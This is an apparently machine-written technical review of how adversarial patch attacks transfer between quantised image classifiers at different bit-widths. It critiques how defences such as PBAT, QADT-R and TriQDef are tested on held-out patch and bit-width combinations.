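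Guesmi and colleagues contrast patches with pixel-level attacks, which change every pixel slightly. Earlier research reached mixed conclusions about whether quantisation helps against these attacks. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found reports of both positive and negative effects. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that the direction of the effect depends on the attack's strength.

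Later studies support that conclusion. In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested four ImageNet architectures with three QAT methods at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits. They computed each attack on the network it targeted, so their results measure direct attacks, not transfer. When PGD could change each colour value by at most half a step on the 0 to 255 scale, a 32-bit ResNet18 classified 14.0% of images correctly. The two working 2-bit versions classified 26.6% and 33.0% correctly.

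The advantage was much smaller when Xiao and colleagues counted an image as correct only if it withstood every attack they tried. The 32-bit network scored 1.3%, and the 2-bit versions scored 5.6% and 3.7%. The 2-bit version that had done better against PGD alone now did worse than the other. With larger budgets, accuracy fell almost to zero at every bit-width. The 2-bit results also come from only three of twelve networks, because the other nine failed to train properly.

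Li and colleagues found the same dependence on attack strength. When PGD could change each colour value by only 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, reducing activations to 2 bits raised accuracy under attack by 33.5 points, compared with only 7.3 for reducing weights to 2 bits. At the more usual limit of 8, networks with ordinary training classified almost no images correctly at any bit-width.

A result in the 2025 paper by Guesmi and colleagues fits poorly with this. At almost the same limit, their QAT network with ordinary training kept an accuracy of 52.6%, while the PTQ network kept 8.3% and the full-precision one 3.2%. Gradient masking may have weakened the attack on the QAT network. Still, 52.6% is far from the near-zero accuracy that Li and colleagues measured, so it is weak evidence that QAT protects a network from faint noise.

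Results on transfer are more consistent. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) found that faint adversarial noise transferred very poorly between full-precision and quantised networks, and between networks at different bit-widths. They suggested that this happens because rounding can change or remove the altered values (which they call quantisation shift) and because the two networks' gradients can point in different directions.

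A small calculation shows how the first cause could leave a patch effective. On the 4-bit grid from the earlier weight example, values are 0.143 apart, so an activation of 0.40 rounds to 0.429. Weak noise that raises the activation to 0.42 has no effect, because 0.42 also rounds to 0.429. A stronger pattern that raises it to 0.51 moves it to the next value, 0.571, so rounding enlarges the change from 0.11 to 0.143.

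*David and Goliath* (2024) reports that, as the noise grew, the accuracy of 8-bit networks stayed level until the noise passed a threshold and then dropped, whereas the accuracy of 32-bit and 16-bit networks declined smoothly. Transfer varied widely with the combination of attack and network, much as it does for LaVAN and GAP.

To examine the second cause, Guesmi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between gradients at different bit-widths, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For patches, the similarity between the 32-bit network and the quantised ones was 0.28 at 8 bits and 0.13 at 5 bits. For faint noise, it fell as low as 0.08 at 2 bits. The gradients were therefore more similar for patches, but 0.28 is still low. LaVAN lost only about 3 points at 8 bits on CIFAR-10, so its success evidently doesn't depend on closely matching gradients.

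The LaVAN and GAP patches also differ from most faint noise in being universal, which might help them transfer regardless of their contrast or shape. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier study in which the same team tested five attacks on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The attacks generally transferred poorly, but the team thought that universal noise might transfer better. The paper also describes another study, in which even universal noise transferred poorly between bit-widths, so it is unclear whether being universal helps. Testing a universal patch and universal faint noise on the same networks would help to answer this.

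Attacks may not transfer equally well from 32 bits to 2 bits and from 2 bits to 32 bits. *TREND* (2020) studied CIFAR-10 networks with quantised input images, weights or activations. Faint noise transferred poorly when the input had only a few bits, and the results depended heavily on the source network. Patches seem less sensitive to the direction of transfer, at least on undefended networks. Guesmi and colleagues reported in 2025 that an 8 × 8 LaVAN patch made at 4 bits succeeded on 89.9% of images against a full-precision network, compared with 88.2% for their standard 8 × 8 patch.

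### What a transferred patch can establish

A transfer experiment gives a lower bound on the success rate an attacker could achieve, because the transferred patch is only one of many the attacker could use. If it fools a 2-bit ResNet-56 on 73.1% of the test images, the best possible patch of the same size must fool it on at least as many.

Trying more source networks can raise that bound. The 73.1% comes from a patch made on the 32-bit version of ResNet-56. When Guesmi and colleagues instead used a patch made on ResNet-20, the success rate against the 2-bit ResNet-56 was 75.2%. The difference is small and could be partly luck in the optimisation, but it shows that the 32-bit version of the target network, though the obvious source, isn't always the best one.

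GAP's 47.9% success rate on the 2-bit ResNet-56 might mean that this network is hard to fool, or that the patch relied on details of the 32-bit network that the 2-bit one lacks. A low transfer rate therefore gives no upper bound on how often other patches could fool the network, so high rates are more informative than low ones. LaVAN's results are good evidence that the 2-bit CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable, but the drop in GAP's success rate does little to show that quantisation protects them.

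Research on faint noise shows that a network can resist transferred attacks and still be easy to attack directly. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* reports that Carlini-Wagner and the Boundary Attack were highly effective against the network on which they were computed, even at low bit-widths, but generally transferred poorly between networks. Carlini-Wagner uses gradients to search for the smallest change that causes an error. The Boundary Attack uses only the network's predicted labels, starting from a random image that the network already misclassifies and moving it gradually towards the original. Quantisation did have some effect, because direct attacks on the quantised networks needed larger changes to the image.

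An experimenter can test whether the patch or the network explains a weak transfer result by optimising a new patch directly on the 2-bit network, with the same size, goal and number of steps. If the success rate rises from 48% to 90%, the transferred patch was the problem. If it stays near 48%, the network may be harder to fool, although gradient masking could also be weakening the attack. A search that needs only the network's outputs, such as PatchAttack, would be a sensible second check.

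The transfer rate is more directly relevant if the attacker has only the 32-bit model and cannot query the device. Even then, it measures the success of only one way of making the patch. The attacker could instead round the published model to several bit-widths and optimise a single patch against all of them, without seeing the device's weights. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) proposes using quantisation in this way to make attacks transfer better.

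## Testing on patch types and bit-widths held out from training

The transfer experiments used networks without a defence. If a network has had patch-based adversarial training (PBAT), a low attack success rate (ASR) may mean that it resists patches in general, or only the ones used in training. To find out which, a researcher has to withhold some kinds of patch from the defence until the final test.

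Patch types and bit-widths need their own held-out split, in addition to the images researchers already hold out for testing. Pasting familiar patches onto new photographs shows only whether the defence copes with new photographs.

### Four coordinates for every test

Four coordinates describe a test of a patch against a quantised network:

- the attack method, such as LaVAN or GAP
- the size and position of the patch
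- the source bit-width, at which the patch is made
- the victim bit-width, at which the attacked network runs

Each combination of patch type, patch size, source bit-width and target bit-width is a cell. For example, an 8 × 8 LaVAN patch made on a 4-bit network and pasted onto images for an 8-bit network belongs to the cell (LaVAN, 8 × 8, 4, 8). A held-out combination is a cell that the researcher uses in neither training nor tuning. The generalisation gap is the attack success rate (ASR) on held-out combinations minus the ASR on combinations seen in training, in percentage points.

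A small gap in attack success rate (ASR) between seen and unseen patches does not make a defence good, because the ASR can be high on both. Guesmi and colleagues (2025) tested Double-Win Quant (DWQ) with LaVAN patches on CIFAR-10 at five victim bit-widths. The ASR was about the same on seen and unseen patches, never more than 0.7 points higher on the unseen ones, but it was above 76% for both at every bit-width.

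For a fixed patch size and position, three methods (LaVAN, GAP and the deformable patch, DPR), five source bit-widths (32, 8, 5, 4 and 2) and the same five victim bit-widths give 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 combinations. A defence that trains a single 8-bit network can cover at most 15 of them during training, those with an 8-bit victim.

### Which cells to withhold

The cells to withhold depend on what the researcher wants to claim. The table lists six claims, roughly from weak to strong.

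| The defence works against | What to withhold | Cells withheld |
|---|---|---|
| A new patch from a known method | Patches optimised from new random starts | None |
| A new size or position | Every 10 × 10 patch, for example | A second grid of 75 |
| A new source bit-width | Source 4, one row of each square | 15 |
| A new victim bit-width | Victim 4, one column of each square | 15 |
| A new method | DPR, one whole square | 25 |
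| A new pairing of familiar values | Any cells, provided every method and bit-width still appears in training | 1 to 70 |

Rerunning a known method from a different random start often produces a similar pattern, so the first claim is easy for a defence to satisfy. A new source bit-width changes only the patch, whereas a new victim bit-width changes the network, which may then lose what it learned about patches. A new method can change the pattern, the outline and the attacker's goal at once.

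The strength of the last claim depends on how many cells the defence trained on. If a researcher withholds only the cell (GAP, 2, 4), the defence has trained on every other cell, and the test is probably easy to pass. At the other extreme, five training cells are enough to include every method and bit-width, for example by using each bit-width once as source and once as victim and spreading the three methods over the five cells. The other 70 cells are new combinations, and a claim that covers them is the strongest in the table. Researchers who report success on "unseen combinations" therefore need to state how many combinations the defence trained on.

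The order is a judgement about difficulty, and passing a harder test doesn't guarantee passing an easier one. A defence might withstand DPR patches made at 32 bits and fail against LaVAN patches made at 4 bits.

A researcher can also withhold several values together. Keeping DPR, source 4 and victim 4 out of training leaves 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 training cells and 43 test cells. Of the test cells, 32 contain one withheld value, 10 contain two, and one contains all three. If the ASR is low in the test cells with one withheld value but much higher in the other 11, the defence handles single changes but not combined ones. Testing each coordinate separately would miss this failure.

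Holding out a bit-width close to one used in training makes for an easy test. In the TriQDef paper, Guesmi and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.25 between the gradients of 5-bit and 4-bit networks, but only 0.13 between those of 4-bit and 2-bit networks. Training a defence at 5 bits probably exposes it to something close to a 4-bit network, so holding out 2 bits is a harder test. Similarly, a training patch shifted two pixels to the left is hardly new and belongs with the training data.

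Some defences are trained at every bit-width used to test them. QADT-R, which Guesmi and colleagues proposed in 2025, draws a bit-width at random from 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2 at each training step and makes its training patches at several simulated precisions. They tested it at the same five bit-widths, so none of the victim models was new by the table's definition. They describe the unseen patches as differing in structure, scale and quantisation parameters. Against LaVAN on CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap was between 1.6 and 2.5 points, compared with 25 to 27 points for PBAT. This is good evidence that QADT-R handles some new patches much better than PBAT, but it doesn't show how either defence would behave at other bit-widths, such as 3 or 6.

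The QADT-R results also show why a paper should give all four coordinates. On CIFAR-10 with unseen patches at 2 bits, QADT-R has an ASR of 21.0% in the main comparison, but the complete defence has 33.9% in an ablation table. The ablation table gives the victim bit-width but not the method, size or source bit-width, so a reader can't tell whether the two figures come from different settings or one is a mistake.

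### Keeping tuning away from the test

A defence can benefit from the test cells even if the network never trains on them. Researchers choose how heavily to weight the adversarial images, how long to train and which of several finished networks to keep. If they make these choices by looking at the ASR on held-out patches, the patches are no longer held out.

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) define a defender's knowledge set as the attacks the defender may use, and they require model selection to draw only on these attacks. The defender has full knowledge if the set matches the attacks in the test, partial knowledge if it contains only some of them, and no knowledge if it contains none. Their example of no knowledge is a defender who prepares for faint noise and then faces patches.

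Tuning on a held-out cell can produce a misleading result without anyone intending it. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a defence, all with a true ASR of 40% on that cell, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest measured rate will be about 36% on average, so reporting it makes the defence look almost 4 points better than it is. Measuring the chosen version again with new patches would remove this bias. The problem is worse if the versions really differ, because the researcher will tend to pick one that happens to suit the held-out cell, and repeating the measurement there won't reveal that it does worse elsewhere.

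Using separate cells for training, tuning and testing avoids this problem. A researcher might train on patches made at 32 and 8 bits, choose settings by the ASR on 5-bit patches, and test once on 2-bit patches. The tuning cells should differ from the training cells because settings chosen on familiar patches may favour a network that has memorised them.

### How patch-based training fares on patches from a new bit-width

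PBAT lost most of its protection when Guesmi and colleagues tested it on patches made at bit-widths it had not been trained on. These unseen LaVAN patches were 8 × 8 patches made at 4 bits and 10 × 10 patches made at 2 bits. The tests covered full-precision networks and networks quantised with QAT or PTQ. The TriQDef paper, which reports the results again, specifies that both kinds of quantised network ran at 8 bits.

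They also tried every patch on networks without a defence. This control matters because the unseen patches might simply be stronger, which would raise the ASR on any network. The table gives ASRs in per cent, with seen patches before the arrow and unseen ones after it. The last column is the rise with PBAT minus the rise without a defence.

| Network and patch size | No defence | PBAT | Extra rise with PBAT, in points |
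|---|---|---|---|
| QAT, 8 × 8 | 81.56 → 83.40 | 40.56 → 71.42 | 29.0 |
| QAT, 10 × 10 | 84.33 → 85.62 | 56.77 → 78.34 | 20.3 |
| PTQ, 8 × 8 | 85.24 → 86.78 | 45.44 → 75.16 | 28.2 |
| PTQ, 10 × 10 | 87.48 → 87.91 | 60.60 → 81.09 | 20.1 |
| Full precision, 8 × 8 | 88.17 → 89.92 | 40.39 → 62.10 | 20.0 |
| Full precision, 10 × 10 | 92.33 → 91.18 | 57.86 → 65.30 | 8.6 |

On the QAT network, the ASR of 8 × 8 patches rose by 30.9 points with PBAT and by 1.8 points without it. About 29 points of the rise are therefore due to the defence's failure to carry over to the new patches. For 10 × 10 patches, the ASR rose by 21.6 points with PBAT and by 1.3 points without it, so the same failure accounts for about 20 points. Guesmi and colleagues (2025) describe the increase as up to 20%, which understates their results.

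When patches were unfamiliar, PBAT lost a similar share of its benefit to the QAT network at both patch sizes. With 8 × 8 patches, it lowered ASR by 41.0 points when the patches were familiar and by 12.0 when they were not, a loss of 71%. With 10 × 10 patches, the benefit fell from 27.6 points to 7.3, a loss of 74%. The loss in points was smaller for the larger patches because PBAT protected less against them to begin with. The PTQ network lost almost the same shares. The full-precision network kept more of the benefit, losing 42% for the smaller patches and 25% for the larger ones.

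These results are strong evidence against the claim that PBAT protects a quantised network from patches in general. The undefended networks responded to the seen and unseen patches almost identically, so nobody could have predicted the failure from how well the patches worked without a defence. (That is also a reason not to trust the ranking of claims too far, since a new source bit-width is only halfway up the list.)

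These results explain the failure less well, because the 10 × 10 patches differ from the 8 × 8 ones in both size and source bit-width. The experiment therefore can't show whether a 2-bit source is worse for PBAT than a 4-bit one. Separating the two effects would take four unseen tests, with both sizes at both bit-widths. If the researchers measured the seen rates on the training patches, part of the rise could also come from the patches being new rather than from their bit-width. Testing newly optimised patches from the training bit-width would settle this. If their ASR on the QAT network were near 41%, the source bit-width would have caused the rise to 71%.

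Another useful control would be to train a second network with PBAT on 4-bit patches and test it on new 4-bit patches. An ASR near 40% would mean that PBAT can make a network resist such patches when they are included in training. An ASR near 70% would mean that they are hard to defend against even after training on them, and that the first network's failure has less to do with generalisation.

### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

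Earlier benchmarks for whole-image attacks centre on this kind of informed comparison. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) define an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer did not know about and that leaves the true label unchanged. They tested 48 adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

They used eight attacks and reserved six for testing. The two that a defence may train on are L∞ noise, which limits how far any single colour value can move, and L2 noise, which limits the overall size of the change. The test attacks are

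- L1 noise, which limits the sum of all the changes
- Elastic, which warps the image
- JPEG, which alters the image in its compressed form
- Fog and Snow, which imitate weather
- Gabor, which covers the image with a striped texture

An optimiser adjusts each of these to fool the network. For example, it sets the brightness and direction of the snowflakes, which then do far more damage than heavy random snow.

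Kang and colleagues ran each attack at six strengths and added up the network's accuracies. They divided this total by the total for networks trained on that attack, then multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means that the defence did as well against the attack as networks trained on it. The mean score over the six test attacks summarises robustness to unforeseen attacks. The table shows the results for training on L∞ noise, with the noise limit on a scale of 0 to 255.

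| Limit in training | Clean accuracy | Score on L∞ noise | Mean score on the six test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training helped against attacks that were not used in training. But raising the limit from 8 to 16 improved the score on L∞ noise and lowered the mean on the test attacks, so a developer who looked only at L∞ noise would choose the network that is worse on average against other attacks. Lower clean accuracy probably explains only part of the fall, because a network trained on strong L2 noise still scored 50.5 on the test attacks with a clean accuracy of only 68.3%. OpenAI's *testing robustness*, a short account of the method, describes the same reversal for L1 noise alone, where training against L∞ noise at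 first helped with both kinds but further training made the network more vulnerable to L1 noise.

The best network trained on L2 noise scored 50.7. Training on both L2 and L∞ noise raised this only to 50.9 and took twice as much computation. Patch defences that rely on more varied patches may also gain little, although patches and faint noise are different enough that the result may not carry over.

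Kang and colleagues also found some improvement from training without adversarial images. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Adding random noise to small areas of the training images, the method in the comparison most similar to a patch, raised the original score to 16.2. These gains are small compared with those from L2 training, but they suggest that a patch defence should have to outperform a network trained with simple random edits as well as an undefended one.

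The choice of attack strengths can change the conclusion. One network trained on L2 noise appeared to resist the Elastic attack when the warping was slight but failed when it was strong. Kang and colleagues therefore set a range of strengths for each attack, from near the point where a network trained on that attack starts to lose accuracy to the point where its accuracy drops below 25% or the images start to confuse people. A researcher could choose patch sizes in the same way, leaving out patches too small to matter or so large that they hide the object.

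*Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* describes a later version of the benchmark, with eighteen new attacks on ImageNet classifiers. It reports many techniques that improve robustness to unforeseen attacks, a more hopeful result than the 2019 finding.

Dai and colleagues built a similar benchmark for CIFAR-10 with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks. The types include three kinds of noise, colour shifts, two kinds of warping, two JPEG attacks, and changes limited by a measure of how different two images look to people. They tested 16 defended networks on all 180 attacks, and none of the networks had trained on the full set. Their score, the competitiveness ratio, is the defence's accuracy under an attack divided by that of a ResNet-18 trained on the same attack, times 100.

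They also measured how abruptly a defence fails just outside its training range. The accuracy of a network trained on L2 noise up to size 0.50 shouldn't collapse at 0.51. Their stability constant compares training attacks with test attacks of nearly the same difficulty, and is the largest change in accuracy relative to the change in difficulty. For patches, this suggests testing sizes just beyond the training range as well as far beyond it. If a defence trained on patches up to 8 × 8 fails at 9 × 9, it has probably fitted the training sizes too closely.

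Neither Dai and colleagues' benchmark nor the 2019 one includes patches confined to a small region or varies the bit-width, so their scores are weak evidence of how well any patch defence works. Their designs are more useful, particularly the comparison of a defence with one trained on the test attack.

### The mean and the worst cell

In Dai and colleagues' benchmark, the best average score across all attacks was 67.76, but no defence scored above 3.30 on the attack that hurt it most. Scores are percentages of a reference network's accuracy, so 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, while random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. Every defence, including the one with the best average, therefore had at least one attack that almost completely defeated it.

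The networks also rank differently on the two scores. The top network by average score was trained on three kinds of noise together and had a clean accuracy of 88.9%. The top network by worst score had a clean accuracy of 72.5%. It came from *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, which adds a penalty term to adversarial training to help it generalise. The three best networks by worst score ranked fourth to sixth by average.

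When Dai and colleagues trained networks on the measure of visual difference, the average score generally rose from one epoch to the next while the worst score fell, mainly because of the Elastic attack. Using the average to decide when to stop training would therefore have selected a network with a lower worst score.

A mean over cells in the 75-cell grid can hide one bad cell. Suppose a researcher withholds DPR, and the ASR is 25% in 24 of the 25 DPR cells and 90% in the cell with source 4 and victim 8. The mean is 27.6%, only 2.6 points above the ASR in the other 24 cells, even though anyone who can run a 4-bit copy of the network can make patches that fool the 8-bit version 90% of the time.

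Since the attacker can't choose the victim's precision, a paper should give the highest ASR for each victim bit-width next to the mean, which adds only five numbers. In this example, the highest ASR for DPR is 90% for 8-bit victims and 25% for every other victim.

The worst cell's measured ASR tends to be too high, because a cell can rank worst partly through measurement error. If all 25 cells had a true ASR of 25% and the measurements had a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest measured rate would be about 29% on average, and higher with more cells. The researcher can correct for this by optimising new patches for the worst cell and measuring it again. A rate of 29% would probably fall back towards 25%, while a rate of 90% would hardly change.

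This problem does not arise in Guesmi and colleagues' PBAT results. They cover only one source bit-width for each patch size, so there are too few unseen cells to calculate a meaningful mean or maximum. Other source bit-widths or methods may raise the ASR of 8 × 8 patches above 71.42% on the same network.

### The objection that no finite set can represent all attacks

Even a large set of held-out cells covers only the cases a researcher chose to include. Dai and colleagues accept that infinitely many attacks leave an image's class unchanged to the eye, and that any benchmark has to pick a few. Kang and colleagues likewise say that their attacks provide no exhaustive guarantee. A defence could pass every held-out test and still fail against an attack published later.

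The statistics support this objection. If researchers could draw attack types at random from all possible types, a defence that fails against 39% of them would still pass six tests about 5% of the time, so six passes can't rule out that failure rate at the usual level of confidence. With eighteen tests, the corresponding failure rate is 15%. Real benchmarks provide weaker evidence than this because researchers choose attacks that are easy to program and optimise, while attackers look for whatever works.

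One reply is that held-out tests refute claims much better than they confirm them, and that refuting claims is useful. PBAT's 71.42% attack success rate is a single result, but it disproves the claim that PBAT protects that network against patches from any bit-width. Without the held-out test, the 40.56% on familiar patches would have been the only published figure. Similarly, in the L∞ results, the networks' ranking under the usual test was wrong for other attacks, and a set of only six attacks was enough to show this.

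A better reply for quantised networks is that two of the four coordinates, the source and victim bit-widths, have few possible values. Hardware supports a limited number of bit-widths, so a researcher can test every source and victim pair that a product will use, without inferring results for untested pairs. In the 75-cell grid, that means 25 pairs for each method. The objection then applies to the method and to the pattern, size and position of the patch, which have endless possibilities.

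A fixed list also loses its value once everyone knows it, because designers of new defences may adjust their methods to suit it even if they never train on its attacks. Kang and colleagues ask designers not to train on the six test attacks, but designers still know what those attacks are. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) address this problem in *RobustBench*, which ranks more than 120 networks under a standard set of attacks on the whole image. They invite outsiders to submit results from attacks designed against a particular defence, especially where the standard attacks seem to have overestimated its robustness.

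Patch benchmarks could do the same and keep some methods secret until designers submit their networks. The held-out set would then be a fairer sample of the patches a defence will face, but it would still be a sample. Only a mathematical certificate, which doesn't rely on sampling, can cover every patch of a given size.

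## What the TriQDef experiments show about unseen combinations

Guesmi and colleagues found that patch-based adversarial training (PBAT) lost most of its protection when the patches came from a new bit-width, and they designed TriQDef to avoid this weakness. In the abstract, they claim that TriQDef lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by over 40% "on unseen patch and quantization combinations". The results support this for new patches on networks running at familiar bit-widths, but the experiments include no network running at a new bit-width. Several of the published figures also need an explanation.

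### One set of weights for five bit-widths

TriQDef trains a single network to run at 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits. All five versions share one set of full-precision weights, and each has its own quantiser, a small module that stores the scales for rounding to its bit-width. The method is a form of quantisation-aware training (QAT), so training adjusts the shared weights in response to errors at any bit-width. A manufacturer can ship the network with whichever quantiser the device needs, and the defence doesn't slow classification.

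Guesmi and colleagues think that a patch made at one bit-width works at another because both versions of the network respond to it in similar ways. TriQDef therefore penalises similarity during training. Its feature disalignment penalty (FDP) compares feature maps, the grids of activations inside the network, when the same patched image passes through at two different bit-widths. It uses two scores:

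- Edge overlap. A filter measures how sharply the activations change at each place, and a steep smooth curve picks out roughly the sharpest 15%. The score is twice the number of places marked in both maps, divided by the total number of marks. If each map has two marks and they share one, the overlap is 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.5.
- Texture similarity. The program divides each map into cells of 4 × 4 values and records how strongly edges run in each direction. The resulting list of numbers is a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), and the score is the cosine similarity between the two lists.

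The penalty is 0.5 times the overlap plus 1.0 times the texture similarity, added up over several early and middle layers and all pairs of bit-widths.

A second penalty, the gradient perceptual dissonance penalty (GPDP), applies the same scores to the pixel gradients that an attacker uses to optimise a patch. The complete loss is

L = L_clean + L_adv + 0.8 × L_FDP + 0.5 × L_GPDP

where L_clean and L_adv measure classification errors on clean and patched images. Half the images in each batch carry patches, which come from a stock made on a full-precision network with various sizes, positions and target classes. TriQDef therefore contains a form of PBAT, and some of its success could come from L_adv alone.

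Starting at 2 bits makes training unstable, so TriQDef adds the bit-widths in stages, beginning with 32 and 8 bits and then introducing 5, 4 and 2. A short calibration run sets each new quantiser's scales before it is added. Training took 1.47 times as long as ordinary QAT on CIFAR-10 and 1.60 times as long on ImageNet, close to PBAT's 1.52 and 1.53.

### Whether similarity explains transfer

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the defence lowers ASR. Guesmi and colleagues compared gradients at different bit-widths and found ordinary cosine similarities of only 0.05 to 0.25, but HOG similarities of 0.80 to 0.82. They attribute patch transfer to this high HOG similarity. But HOG values are never negative, so even unrelated gradients can score high. For example, two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Without HOG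 scores for unrelated images or networks, it's hard to say whether the reported scores are high. They are also almost the same for every pair of bit-widths, so they can't explain why transfer weakens as precision falls.

Sharing the weights also limits how different the versions can become. Rounding to 8 bits barely changes a weight, so the 32-bit and 8-bit versions will respond to a patch in much the same way whatever the penalty. The 2-bit version can differ more. Measuring the similarities again after training would show whether the penalties had reduced them, but the paper doesn't report these measurements. The defence may still work, perhaps for another reason.

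### The earlier defence, QADT-R

QADT-R, which Guesmi and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the same five bit-widths but draws them at random instead of adding them in stages. It also makes its training patches on quantised versions of the network, whereas TriQDef normally makes them at full precision.

QADT-R, which has no penalty on similarity, makes the gradients used in training slightly longer and adds random noise to them, with the aim of disrupting an attacker's optimisation. But an attacker works on the finished network, so the noise can matter only through the trained weights. The altered gradients also seem to contribute least of the three components. Removing them alone raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 at 2 bits by 1.9 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for removing the random bit-widths and 8.2 for removing the quantised patches.

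On CIFAR-10, LaVAN patches not used in training had an attack success rate against QADT-R of 30.1% at 32 bits and 21.0% at 2 bits. On ImageNet, the rates were 35.4% at 32 bits and 23.7% at 2 bits.

### Percent and percentage points

A defence that lowers the ASR from 50% to 30% reduces it by 20 percentage points, or by 40% in relative terms. "Over 40%" could refer to either kind of reduction. The table compares the ASRs, in per cent, for PBAT and TriQDef on unseen patches.

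| Dataset and attack | Bit-width | PBAT | TriQDef | Fall in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LaVAN | 32 | 77.2 | 35.6 | 41.6 | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, LaVAN | 5 | 73.7 | 33.3 | 40.4 | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, LaVAN | 4 | 67.8 | 29.1 | 38.7 | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, LaVAN | 2 | 65.3 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, GAP | 32 | 75.3 | 32.5 | 42.8 | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, GAP | 2 | 63.2 | 25.5 | 37.7 | 60% |
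| ImageNet, LaVAN | 32 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 41.4 | 53% |
| ImageNet, LaVAN | 2 | 64.6 | 30.7 | 33.9 | 52% |
| ImageNet, GAP | 32 | 76.5 | 39.4 | 37.1 | 48% |
| ImageNet, GAP | 2 | 62.1 | 32.9 | 29.2 | 47% |

The main results compare TriQDef with two rival defences, PBAT and Double-Win Quant (DWQ), across three attacks (LaVAN, GAP and PatchAttack), two datasets and four bit-widths, giving 48 comparisons on unseen patches. The relative reduction in attack success rate is above 40% in all 48, with a minimum of 40.1%. The absolute reduction exceeds 40 percentage points in 24 of the 48, including 10 of the 24 comparisons with PBAT.

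As a relative reduction, the claim is accurate for the main results, but there is one exception in the results for the deformable patch (DPR), which Guesmi and colleagues give in an appendix. On ImageNet at 5 bits, PBAT has an ASR of 75.2% on unseen patches and TriQDef has 45.7%, a relative reduction of 39.2%, which falls just short of the claim.

The fall in percentage points is more useful than the relative reduction for deciding whether to use the defence. Of every 1,000 attacks on a 2-bit network, TriQDef stops 380 more LaVAN attacks than PBAT on CIFAR-10, but only 292 more GAP attacks on ImageNet. A relative reduction also looks larger when the starting rate is low. For familiar LaVAN patches at 2 bits on ImageNet, the ASR is 37.1% with PBAT and 28.5% with TriQDef, which is a relative reduction of 23% but a fall of only 8.6 points.

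Much of TriQDef's lead over PBAT on unseen patches comes from PBAT doing worse on them. With LaVAN on CIFAR-10 at 2 bits, the lead is 13.5 points on familiar patches and 38.0 on unseen ones. PBAT's attack success rate rises by 25.6 points from familiar to unseen patches, while TriQDef's rises by 1.1.

### What "unseen" covers

Guesmi and colleagues count a patch as unseen if training included no patch with the same combination of size, location and generation bit-width (also called source bit-width). TriQDef's training patches came from a full-precision network, so patches generated at 4 or 2 bits count as unseen. Testing on them is useful because PBAT failed on such patches.

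In TriQDef, "unseen quantization combinations" are new patches, some of them made at new source bit-widths, used against networks at bit-widths the defence trained on. The definition doesn't include the victim's bit-width, and the main results cover victims at 32, 5, 4 and 2 bits, all of which were used in training. The experiments provide no evidence about devices that run at 3 or 6 bits. They also leave out 8-bit victims, although TriQDef trains at 8 bits and many devices use that bit-width.

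Testing a new bit-width would take little work, because a researcher could calibrate a 3-bit quantiser for the trained weights and run the same patches without retraining the network. TriQDef is designed to make versions at different bit-widths respond differently from one another, so low ASRs at 2 and 4 bits may not reliably predict the ASR at 3.

The attack method isn't new either, because LaVAN, GAP and DPR each appear in both the familiar and the unseen tests. PatchAttack makes patches for each image by querying the victim model, so it is unclear what a familiar patch would be.

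Each published ASR is an average over patch sizes, positions and generation settings. The paper doesn't give the number of settings or the highest ASR among them, so an average of 27.3% could include a patch that succeeds far more often. It also doesn't make clear which network the researchers used to make the test patches. If they used an undefended network, the low ASRs show that its patches transfer poorly to TriQDef, but they don't show how well TriQDef resists patches made on TriQDef itself.

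### How much worse TriQDef does on unseen patches

The table gives TriQDef's generalisation gap between familiar and unseen patches, in percentage points.

| Attack and dataset | 32-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN, CIFAR-10 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| LaVAN, ImageNet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| GAP, CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| GAP, ImageNet | 6.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
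| DPR, CIFAR-10 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| DPR, ImageNet | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The gap for LaVAN is small, and the values of 0.7 and 1.1 could be due to chance if each rate came from a single pass over CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Under GAP, the gap on CIFAR-10 is larger, at 8 to 9 points for 5, 4 and 2 bits. Yet the text gives an increase of 2.1% "on CIFAR-10 under GAP" as an example of how well TriQDef generalises. No GAP result in the table matches that number, either in points or as a relative increase. The gap for LaVAN on ImageNet at 32 bits is 2.1 points, so the sentence may name the wrong attack and dataset.

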